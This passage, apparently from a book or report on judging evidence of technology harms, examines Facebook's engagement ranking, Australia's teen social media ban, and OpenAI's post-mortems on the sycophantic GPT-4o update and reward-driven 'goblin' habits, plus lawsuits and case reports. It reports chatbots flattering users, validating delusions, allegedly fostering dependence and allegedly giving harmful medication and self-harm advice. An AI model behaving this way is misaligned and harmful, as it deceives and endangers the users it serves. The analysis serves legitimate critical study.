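Staggered launches let researchers repeat the comparison many times, but using colleges that already have the app as the comparison can hide its effect. Suppose the app adds 2 points to low mood in its first year at a college and another 2 in its second, and nothing else changes. If college B gets the app a year after college A, low mood rises by 2 points at both colleges during B's first year with the app. Comparing B with A would then give an estimated effect of zero, even though the app had harmed students at both. Colleges still without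 the app are a safer comparison.

### Facebook's launch at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread from college to college. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates it reached each college with a national survey of students' health. After Facebook came to a college, students' mental health got worse, and more students said that poor mental health had affected their academic work.

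*Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) reports that depression rose by 9% and generalized anxiety disorder by 12%. These are relative increases, so a 9% rise would take a rate from 10% to 10.9%. Happier Lives Institute puts the effect on a general scale of mental health at −0.09 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues think the likely cause was unfavourable comparison with other students.

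This is good evidence that a social network can harm the average student, but it is not evidence about ranking. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the early site had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content. It therefore had no engagement formula to optimise and no learned behaviour that could have caused the harm. Happier Lives Institute suggests that years of engineering for engagement have since made the product worse for users. That is plausible, but a modern feed of strangers' videos may also prompt fewer comparisons with classmates than their profiles did.

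Facebook reached Harvard and other selective colleges early. The calculation removes permanent differences between those colleges and the rest, but not differences in how fast their students' mental health was changing. Once every college had Facebook, no comparison group remained, so the method cannot estimate the effects of a decade of use.

### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, large platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that don't can be fined up to A$54.6 million, according to *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026). Only one in four teenagers had planned to stop using social media when the ban began.

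Most children who used social media kept using it after Australia banned accounts for under-16s. *Early days, early insights*, a report by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, compares surveys of children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban with surveys three months into it.

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Have an account on a restricted platform | 52% | 42% |
| Use at least one restricted platform | 86% | 81% |
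| Use social media daily | 61% | 58% |

About half of the children who kept their accounts said the platform had not yet checked their age. Few reported tricks such as using someone else's identity document. Messaging and gaming increased, while sport, time with friends and lost sleep hardly changed. Among children who used social media, the share whose parents did not know about it rose from one in four to one in three. eSafety calls this a possible unintended consequence, though some parents may have assumed the law had worked.

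Because so many children kept their accounts, these figures are a poor test of whether social media harms them. Suppose that having an account lowers a child's well-being by 0.2 standard deviations and that losing it reverses the damage. A 10-point fall in the share of children with accounts would then raise average well-being by only

0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 standard deviations

Internet Retailing's *More than 80 per cent of Aussie kids* reports that the regulator's findings come from 803 children. That sample is too small to detect such a change.

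An independent study had a comparison group but was even smaller. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents, some of whom were old enough to keep their accounts. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. A simple difference-in-differences calculation gives

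−9 − (+9) = −18 points

That would be a large effect, but half of it comes from six more people in the older group using social media daily (80 out of 100 before the ban and 86 out of 97 afterwards). It is hard to believe that daily use in the younger group would also have risen by 9 points in a few months without the ban.

Barnes and colleagues relied instead on a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below an age limit with people just above it, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. Only 49 participants under 16 and 38 older ones were close enough to the limit to be included in the analysis of daily use. The 95% confidence interval for the effect ran from −92 to +83 percentage points, which includes almost every possible result. They had planned for a sample large enough to detect a 45-point gap, so they could easily have missed a smaller but useful reduction.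 Interference is a problem here too, because a 15-year-old and a 16-year-old may be in the same class. If the younger one leaves Snapchat, the older one has less reason to open it.

The adolescents in this study did not appear to be replacing social media with chatbots. Between 23% and 40% of each age group said they had spent less time with AI companions since the ban, and only 8–12% said they had spent more.

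*Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a survey of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15. Of these, 57 had lost an account and 105 had kept or created one, so at least 26 had lost one account but still had another. The respondents' daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024, before the ban. But the surveys were almost two and a half years apart, and use might have risen in that time without the ban.

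The number of accounts a company removes does not measure how many children left, because one child can have several accounts and open another after losing one. Meta said it had removed more than 1.5 million accounts it judged to belong to under-16s, according to The Irish Times' *One year on from Australia's social media ban* (2026). *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People* had estimated that the ban would affect fewer people than that, roughly 1,194,000 across all platforms.

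Even a ban that everyone obeyed would not isolate the effect of ranking. It would remove friends' messages, strangers' videos and the recommender system together, and children could still watch some public videos without an account.

### The dispute over average effects on adolescents

The ban's effects remain uncertain, and researchers still disagree about what the older evidence shows. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) argues that the harm is large enough to change national rates of mental illness. Their chapter in the World Happiness Report (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 trials in which people cut down on social media. Depression fell by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28.

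The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 social media experiments and found an average benefit of 0.088 from cutting back, with a confidence interval that included zero. Other researchers reanalysed his data and found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse (−0.175), while longer ones made them feel better (+0.156). Haidt and Rausch conclude that the benefit is real, but that short-lived withdrawal symptoms lowered Ferguson's average.

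Withdrawal is a reasonable explanation, but analysts who divide studies by length and outcome after seeing the results have many chances to find a favourable subset. The Happier Lives Institute also objects to prioritising depression and anxiety over other measures of well-being. It thinks the trials somewhat favour cutting down but are inconclusive.

Survey evidence can look trivial or alarming depending on how researchers express it. In a meta-analysis of 226 studies, the correlation between social media use and a broad measure of well-being was 0.01. For depression alone it was 0.13, which still accounts for less than 2% of the variation between people. Yet British 14-year-old girls who used social media for more than five hours a day were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as those who used it for less than an hour. These figures can all be correct, because most people are not at the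 extremes. Nowak describes a lack of clear evidence that social media apps harm most adolescents, but a minority could still be seriously harmed.

Expert reviews of the same question may give different answers. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports cited similar types of research, but less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

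### Do AI friends make people lonely?

Part of the dispute concerns reverse causation, the possibility that teenagers spend longer on social media because they are depressed. Haidt and Rausch accept that some studies find influence in both directions, but they think there is stronger evidence that use predicts later depression.

The same problem arises with chatbots. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 404 Media reported in November 2026 that a third of them had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier. This could happen even if AI had no effect on loneliness. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely people and a quarter of the others turn to an AI friend. Then 46% of those with an AI friend would be lonely, compared with 22% of the rest.

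| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an AI friend | 150 | 175 | 46% |
| Do not | 150 | 525 | 22% |

Users are twice as likely as non-users to be lonely, even though we assumed the chatbot had no effect on them. The correlation could remain even if the chatbot reduced loneliness. If 30 of the 150 lonely users stopped being lonely because of the chatbot, 37% of users would still be lonely, compared with 22% of non-users.

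A one-time survey cannot distinguish these cases from one in which the chatbot drives friends away. Gallup also found that about 93% of the young people had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those with AI companions cannot have been using them to replace all human company. Measuring loneliness before people first try an AI friend would help establish whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, but something else, such as a move to a new town, could still cause both. The four-week ChatGPT trial could not settle the question either.

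### How ranking changes what people post

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research should look at the people who post as well as those who read a feed or talk to a chatbot. When a ranking system gives some messages more attention, people who post learn what spreads, and the messages available to everyone gradually change. If this is right, a feed could do serious damage even if switching one reader to a different feed barely changed that reader's beliefs.

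A simple calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that 10% of posts are hostile and that an engagement-based feed gives each hostile post 20% more views than other posts. In each round, publishers adjust how much of each kind they post in proportion to the views it received. The ratio of hostile to other posts then grows by a factor of 1.2 per round, or about 6.2 over ten rounds.

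| Share of hostile posts | At the start | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 10% | 41% |
| Engagement-based feed | 12% | 45% |

An experiment run after the tenth round would show that ranking adds 4 points (45% versus 41%), but it would miss the 31-point rise that ranking had already caused in both feeds. The actual change might be much smaller, because the invented publishers chase only views, while real ones also act out of habit and care about reputation and truth.

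Clementson's article is a commentary and does not measure this effect. The political scientist Kevin Munger makes a related argument from his own supply-and-demand model, in which feedback from audiences to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. William Brady, who led the later Bluesky experiment, published more direct evidence with colleagues in 2021. They analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users and found that people who received more likes and shares for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. Two small experiments, with 240 participants in total, supported the result.

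This is evidence that people who post learn from rewards, but the rewards came from other users and would exist to some extent in any feed. Researchers could isolate the effect of ranking by comparing what the same publishers posted on two platforms before and after only one of them changed its ranking formula. The BuzzFeed head's complaint about Facebook's 2018 change suggests what such a comparison might find, but it is one publisher's account.

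The Bluesky experiment's null result for posting is only weak evidence against Clementson, because the researchers changed what participants read but left the audience for their posts largely unchanged. A proper test would change how many people see participants' posts.

The argument also affects how to interpret null results about misinformation. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, analysed two large panels of Americans with records of their online activity, one on the 2020 election and one on COVID-19. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. If false stories spread from social media to television and conversation, people who rarely used the platforms would encounter them too, and the comparison would understate the harm. But dismissing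 Garrett's result for this reason requires separate evidence that the supply of false stories changed and that the change misled people.

### Fewer public questions, more code

Generative systems can reduce the information available to everyone even when each user benefits. Before ChatGPT, a programmer who got stuck might post a question on Stack Overflow, where thousands of others could later read the answer. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, nobody else sees the answer.

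Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured this change in a 2024 difference-in-differences study. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less capable. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. The quality of posts, as other users rated them, did not change significantly, and experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, so ChatGPT was replacing more than repetitive or careless questions.

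The evidence on Wikipedia is less consistent. A 2024 study by Neal Reeves and colleagues found no fall in page views or edits across twelve language editions after ChatGPT's launch, although views grew less in languages where ChatGPT was available. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported that page views by humans had fallen by about 8% in a year. It blamed generative AI and social media for changing how people look for information. The figure has no comparison group, so the share of the fall due to chatbots is unknown.

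Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. If coding activity rose by the full 180%, each release would involve about 2.2 times as much of it as before (2.8 / 1.3).

None of these findings is enough to establish a harm to society.

| Finding | What would make it a harm |
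|---|---|
| Fewer posts on Stack Overflow | Later programmers cannot find answers that someone would once have posted |
| Fewer visits to Wikipedia | Volunteers and donors drift away, and articles get worse |
| More coding activity per release | Extra code overwhelms the people who review it, or makes software less reliable |

The fall in posts on Stack Overflow comes closest to a societal harm, because public answers are a shared resource and the site lost useful posts along with poor ones. But programmers who can get a good answer from a chatbot may not miss them. The loss would matter most for new tools and unusual faults, where a model has few earlier answers to learn from. The drop in visits to Wikipedia is not a harm if readers still get accurate information and the encyclopedia keeps its editors. In the software result, extra activity achieved disappointingly little, but this injured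 no one. These effects, like the growing similarity of AI-assisted stories, depend on how many people use the tools, and a trial with a few hundred users would miss them.

### Small effects across a billion users

An effect too small to matter to a typical person can still affect many people. Suppose symptoms of depression follow a bell curve and the worst 10% of people meet the threshold for a diagnosis. If a product shifts the whole curve slightly toward worse symptoms, some people who were just below the threshold cross it.

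| Average worsening (standard deviations) | Share above the threshold | Extra cases among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.2% | 1.8 million |
| 0.03 | 10.5% | 5.4 million |
| 0.09 | 11.7% | 17 million |

The last row uses the estimated effect of Facebook's launch, 0.09 standard deviations. Happier Lives Institute makes a similar argument, and adds that this is about as large as the benefit it found from giving cash to people in extreme poverty. But applying the figure to a billion users assumes that teenagers in Jakarta today resemble American students in the mid-2000s, and that a video feed affects people as a directory of classmates did. It also assumes that everyone gets slightly worse. The same average could arise if 9% of users got worse by a full standard deviation and the rest did not change, in which case the priority would be to identify the users who got worse.

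Multiplying by a billion users enlarges measurement errors as much as real effects. Suppose a product has no effect on depression, and 10% of both users and non-users are depressed. Because users see more posts about mental health, 90% of depressed users recognise their symptoms and report them in a survey, compared with 88% of depressed non-users. The survey then finds depression in 9.0% of users and 8.8% of non-users. Across a billion users, that 0.2-point gap could be mistaken for 2 million extra cases caused by the product.

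A larger sample would make this mistake look more convincing. With a million people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.04 points, so the false gap would be five times the standard error and easily significant. Researchers could check whether the gap also appears in records that depend less on how people describe themselves, such as hospital admissions for self-harm. If the product launched at different times in different places, they could also check whether the gap appears in each place only after the product arrives.

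## Company documents and post-mortems

Internal documents can show what a company wanted from a product and what its staff knew, because they record the goal, the metric used as a proxy for it, the warnings and the decision. Hospital records and launch dates can't show this, but they can help to show that the product harmed people. Internal documents are weaker evidence of the harm itself, since staff may write about a harm they are worried about without having measured it.

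Outsiders mostly see internal company records through leaks, where someone else chooses the documents, or through post-mortems, where the company writes its own account of what went wrong. Leaks are the main source of information about Facebook's 2018 ranking change. OpenAI has published post-mortems on the 2025 GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and on its models' harmless tendency to mention goblins.

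### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that its feed would favour posts that started conversations between friends and relatives, such as a friend's request for travel recommendations. Mosseri, who ran the feed, warned publishers that they would reach fewer people and promised to keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Facebook had therefore foreseen one way people could game a reward for comments, but not the one that later caused the most trouble.

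Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report a second motive from the leaked documents: comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. Both motives may have been sincere. Time spent did fall, and company tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users.

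The company used a points system, known internally as MSI, as a proxy for meaningful interactions. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. The points were then multiplied by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Staff had doubts about parts of this system early on. Each emoji reaction had counted as five likes since 2017, and *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) quotes an employee's warning that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook's surveyors that their feeds had got worse. BuzzFeed's head, Jonah Peretti, emailed his complaint that autumn. He had a commercial reason to object, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the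 first half of the year, but Facebook's own data scientists cited his email in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what European political parties had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The same year, data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

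### What managers did with the warnings

The clearest record of a warning reaching someone with the power to act dates from April 2020, when Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, briefed Zuckerberg on several fixes. One would have removed a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook had already removed the boost for political and health posts, after tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. By Stepanov's account, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

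Zuckerberg apparently would have removed the boost if doing so had required no tradeoff, which suggests that divisive posts were a side effect and not an aim. But by then he knew about the problem and had limited what he would give up to reduce it. The company probably had not anticipated the harm in January 2018, but it now foresaw and accepted it.

The emoji weights changed more slowly than the warnings arrived.

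| Date | Value of an angry reaction | Value of a "love" or "sad" reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 likes | 5 likes |
| 2018 | 4 likes | 4 likes |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 likes | 1.5 likes |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 likes |

In July 2019, Facebook staff proposed treating the reactions differently, but managers dropped the idea at the last minute because, an employee later explained, they were cautious about distinguishing between emotions. When Facebook eventually set the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before.

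Angry reactions were only a small part of the system. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied only about 2.1 billion of the 120 billion points from these three sources, less than 2%. They could matter a great deal to a post that attracted little else. An angry argument in the comments could still push a post up the rankings after angry reactions stopped counting.

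Companies also make some decisions for reasons other than engagement. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes an internal post from August 2019 about a shelved update that would have favoured high-quality news. The post's author wrote that the company shelved it for fear of being accused of bias against conservatives. Other failures were accidental. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. An average post scored in the hundreds, but a few scored as much as a billion, so halving a harmful post's score could leave it at the top of the feed.

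### Checking the leaked account from outside

The documents are strong evidence of what Facebook rewarded and what its staff feared, but it is harder to establish whether the change made politics angrier. In a Washington Post report reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2021), an outside analysis of Polish parties' pages found that negative posts were more likely to be among the most shared after 2018. However, the opposition party Civic Platform seemed to turn more negative in 2015, after losing an election, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. The analysis neither confirms nor refutes the claim in Facebook's report that one party's posts had become 80% negative, because the report did not name the party and much of the campaigning took place on unofficial pages.

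Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, used a much larger collection of 193 million posts from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. They used trends from before the change to forecast what would have happened without it. In the first year after the change, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than forecast, while the number of political posts was close to the forecast. That implies the total number of posts was about 13% lower than forecast (1 − 1/1.155).

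Zaman and colleagues conclude that the change filtered out non-political posts. But they counted every post that pages published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone. A ranking formula cannot remove posts from that count. If their estimate is right, pages must have published fewer non-political posts, perhaps because these no longer reached many people. That would fit Peretti's complaint that self-care articles and animal stories had trouble reaching readers. The forecast also assumes that nothing else changed the trend, which is doubtful in a year with American midterm elections.

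*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) examined more than a thousand local parties. It found that near the end of 2018, posts by local Republican parties began to attract far more comments, shares and reactions than those by local Democratic parties, but only on Facebook. The paper calls a change to Facebook's ranking algorithm a possible cause. Reuning said that nobody outside the company could identify the cause without the actual algorithm, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. To identify it, a researcher would need Facebook's launch dates and the scores it gave the posts.

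In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations. He argued that a company can take research seriously without adopting every fix a researcher proposes. Vanian (2021), in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple*, reported that Zuckerberg told investors critics were using leaked documents to paint "a false picture" of the company. Spokespeople also said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

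That last point is true, but it rebuts a larger claim than the documents support, since rewarding angry posts can make politics worse without having started the trend. The complaint about selection is stronger, because the whistleblower Frances Haugen, a former product manager, chose what to copy, and reporters chose what to quote. Harvard's FBarchive has made more than 800 of the documents searchable since October 2023, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Readers can now check many of the quotations in context, though they still can't see documents that Haugen didn't copy. But Clegg's reply did not dispute the weights, and Facebook could have published whatever its critics had left out.

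### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published its fuller account of the flattering update on 2 May 2025, a week after the launch. The update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that each change looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

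As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.12 towards flattery.

| Changes included | Lead of the frank reply |
|---|---|
| None | +0.30 |
| Any one | +0.18 |
| Any two | +0.06 |
| All three | −0.06 |

A team that tested each of the three changes separately would see the frank reply win in every test. Removing any one change from the final version would also have prevented the flattery, so calling one of them the sole cause would be misleading.

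OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said the changes "may have played a part". Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* collects other explanations that OpenAI employees had offered. One model designer blamed the system message, a standing instruction that the model receives before each conversation. The head of model behaviour said the company had not used feedback with enough nuance. These explanations are compatible, but only retraining the model with one change left out at a time would show how much each contributed, and OpenAI reported no such test.

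OpenAI is more definite about the launch. Its offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. No test before the launch tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so a model that harmed a well-meaning user by agreeing too readily could pass them.

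OpenAI relied on the quantitative results rather than the testers' impressions and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

### Does "unintended" still fit?

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and wrote of "unintended side effects". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a more complicated account.

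They report that OpenAI compared several candidate versions in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Return visits had become an important measure by then. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

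That conflicts with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, or if the testers' written reports used vaguer words. The difference matters because if OpenAI overruled a specific warning, it accepted a known risk.

The evidence still supports calling the flattery unintended. OpenAI had told its models to avoid flattery, and it withdrew HH within days even though the A/B test had favoured that version. But the company intended people to come back, and it selected a version that achieved this. Nobody has shown how much of the increase in return visits came from flattery rather than better answers.

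The word "unanticipated" fits less well. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back had carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her concerns went back to 2020, when people were becoming attached to chatbot companions built on OpenAI's technology. Her account is good evidence that people in the company understood the general danger, but it does not show that anyone predicted how HH in particular would behave.

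OpenAI's decisions after the rollback are stronger evidence that it accepted some of the harm. The company described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version. OpenAI therefore knew from late April that its main product still flattered people, but kept that version because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A less validating model, GPT-5, became the default in August.

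The pressure to increase use continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This is a good example of what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", but it is not evidence that anyone wanted the flattery back.

Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) goes further, alleging that GPT-4o collected intimate details about its users and used them to keep people "hooked and engaged". If OpenAI designed it to do so, users' dependence was not a side effect. The complaint also alleges that Altman cut months of safety testing to a week before the model's original release in 2024, which was a separate decision from the one in April 2025. Lawyers write complaints to win cases, and a court has to test both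 claims against the company's records.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows more clearly how to trace a learned behaviour to its source, using a harmless example. The company's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI first noticed this after releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of its verbal habits. They found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies since the launch. The increase did not seem alarming, and its cause stayed unknown until references to creatures became more frequent again in GPT-5.4.

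The investigators then looked at where the word appeared. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, and one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblins. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response with this personality as without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

If the models had picked up the habit from the internet, it should have been spread more evenly. But the concentration alone did not show that training was involved, because Nerdy's instructions told the model to use language playfully, and that could have been enough to make it mention goblins.

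To distinguish between the two explanations, the investigators examined outputs the model had written during reinforcement learning. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If the answers had come from different tasks, the higher scores might only have shown that the reward favoured tasks in which creatures happened to come up.

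This did not explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI tracked the word during training with and without those instructions and found that its use increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases. According to OpenAI, training on the Nerdy reward changed the model generally, and developers then reused some of the model's outputs as examples for later training. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, and unusually many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

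OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, so the habit no longer depended on the instructions that first encouraged it. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins.

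This account is strong because each step has its own evidence. The company identified the goal (a playful personality), the reward used as a proxy for it, the preference in that reward, and the share of real conversations affected. The GPT-4o post-mortem identifies a suspected reward but gives no comparable figures for how that reward scored flattering and frank answers to the same question.

The evidence that the behaviour spread is less direct than the evidence that the reward favoured creatures. Two rates can rise together because a behaviour transfers from one setting to another or because something else raises both. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creatures, not the size of the preference. A stronger test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare how often they mention goblins in ordinary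 conversations. OpenAI reported no such experiment, perhaps because it would be expensive for such a minor problem.

*The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary on OpenAI's findings, points out that the company could trace this habit because a simple text search finds the word. A model's preference for one framing of an ambiguous question would be much harder to spot. Sycophancy is also hard to spot because "You're right" is sometimes the correct answer, so an investigator has to know whether the user was right before counting it as flattery. The commentary also argues that most unwanted effects of rewards probably go unnoticed. This is plausible, but one conspicuous case cannot establish how many hidden ones there are.

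### Who can check a company's own account

Outsiders can count mentions of goblins in the replies they receive, but repeating OpenAI's analysis would require its reward signals, training outputs and usage data. No outside team has replicated either post-mortem. Commentaries that quote the 76.2% figure add no independent support for it.

The company's interests also differ between the two cases. The goblin story is funny and makes the investigators look capable, so OpenAI had little reason to hide anything. With GPT-4o, it had good reason to describe the problem as an oversight rather than a choice. Its admission that it launched the model despite testers' doubts is credible because it is embarrassing. Its statement that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy needs checking, since it reduces the company's blame and employees have given a different account. Those employees may have had interests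 of their own, and some spoke anonymously, so their account needs checking too.

Investigators with legal powers may be able to do this. They can subpoena documents that neither the company nor a leaker would choose to release. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). For the April 2025 launch, the most useful documents would be the dated messages from the Slack channel, a list of the managers who read them before the release, and any estimate of how many fewer return visits a less flattering version would have brought.

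## Case reports, incident records and official findings

Lawsuits that give access to a company's messages often begin with an injured person. A well-documented case can establish that the person was harmed, and a chat log can show what a chatbot wrote in the days before. One case cannot show how common the harm is. It also cannot prove by itself that the chatbot caused the harm, because nobody can observe how the same person would have fared without the chatbot.

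### What one case can show

In 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs showed that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and assured her that she was not crazy. The logs are direct evidence of the chatbot's behaviour and provide a plausible explanation of how the delusion grew. But she had also lost sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either can contribute to psychosis.

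Doctors who suspect that a drug has caused a reaction sometimes stop the drug and see whether the reaction returns when the patient takes it again. The woman recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication and relapsed three months later. She was still spending long sessions with chatbots, but she had also stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, so the relapse cannot be attributed specifically to the chatbots.

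Some alleged harms are easier to trace. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that controlled her seizures. The chat log would show whether it did, pharmacy records may show whether she followed the schedule, and stopping these drugs is a known cause of dangerous seizures. A court would still have to consider whether she would have stopped taking the medication without the schedule.

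Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a claim that is harder to judge. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. A chat log could confirm the encouragement, but it would not show how much the encouragement contributed, because bipolar disorder can cause delusions and suicidal episodes without a chatbot.

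Individual reports can also serve as warnings. By March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was getting emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody had before, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. OpenAI could not determine from those emails how many people were in trouble, but they arrived before the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering, so they are relevant to what the company could foresee.

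### Crises among 800 million users

A New York Times investigation of OpenAI found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, including Adam Raine, a teenager. Reporters searched for these cases, so there may be many more, and the count cannot be used to calculate a rate.

Clinical records at least cover a defined group of patients. A Danish team including the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health, most commonly by worsening delusions. Clinicians had not asked every patient about chatbots, so the search probably missed some cases. The notes also don't always show whether the delusions or the heavy use came first.

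In October 2025 OpenAI published its own estimates of how many users show signs of distress in a given week. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in a week's conversations | Share of users | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

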